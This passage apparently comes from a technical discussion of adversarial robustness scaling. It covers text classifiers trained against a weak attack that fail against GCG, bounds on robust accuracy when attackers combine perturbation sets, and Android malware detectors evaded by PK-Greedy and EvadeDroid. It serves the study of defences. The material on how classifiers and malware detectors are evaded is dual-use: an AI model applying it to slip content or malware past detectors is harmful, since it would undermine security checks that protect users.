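For text classifiers, a larger model does not make up for training on the wrong attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models of several sizes to recognize spam and other categories, and set a target of less than 10% success for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to insert. After training on a weaker attack that tries random pieces, no model of any size met the target. A model much larger than those tested might still meet it, but the results show no sign of this.

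### Whether the two limits are the same

Let R(S) be a model's true robust accuracy on a perturbation set S. If the attacker may also use a second set, S′, then

$$R(S \cup S') \le \min\big(R(S),\, R(S')\big)$$

The Android detector above has a robust accuracy of 63.6% against PK-Greedy, but at most 0.3% against an attacker who can choose between PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

The min-max objective trains the model to resist only the changes in its own set. A classifier could reach the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255, fail on every image with 20 altered pixels, and still meet the objective. On CIFAR-10, performance levels off even when the model is trained and tested on the same set of changes with a strong search, because of invalid images, imperfect data and the limits of the networks. I would therefore treat failure against a new kind of change as a separate phenomenon.

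A practical way to tell the two limits apart is to add the missing kind of change to training. A model trained on few-pixel changes had about 35% accuracy against them, compared with less than 10% for the norm-limited models. Within the 8/255 limit, no kind of change is missing from training, and even a very large increase in compute added only about three percentage points. Widening the perturbation set can also expose a new limit inside the wider set, since the model trained on few-pixel changes still fails on about two-thirds of images.

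The malware result is harder to classify. If the perturbation set contains every edit that preserves a program's behaviour, then PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid are two ways of searching the same set, and the 0.3% means that the training attack missed most of the harmful edits. This would be a failure of the inner maximization, like that of the Cityscapes model that trained on three-step PGD and failed against longer attacks within the same limit.

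Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on small images and found good evidence that it reaches losses close to the worst case. There is no comparable evidence for edits to programs, where each attack has its own list of permitted changes. A detector's score against a few named attacks therefore cannot show where malware detection as a whole levels off. The score may rise when training covers more kinds of edit, as GreedyBlock's results suggest, or fall when someone invents an attack that uses a new kind of edit.
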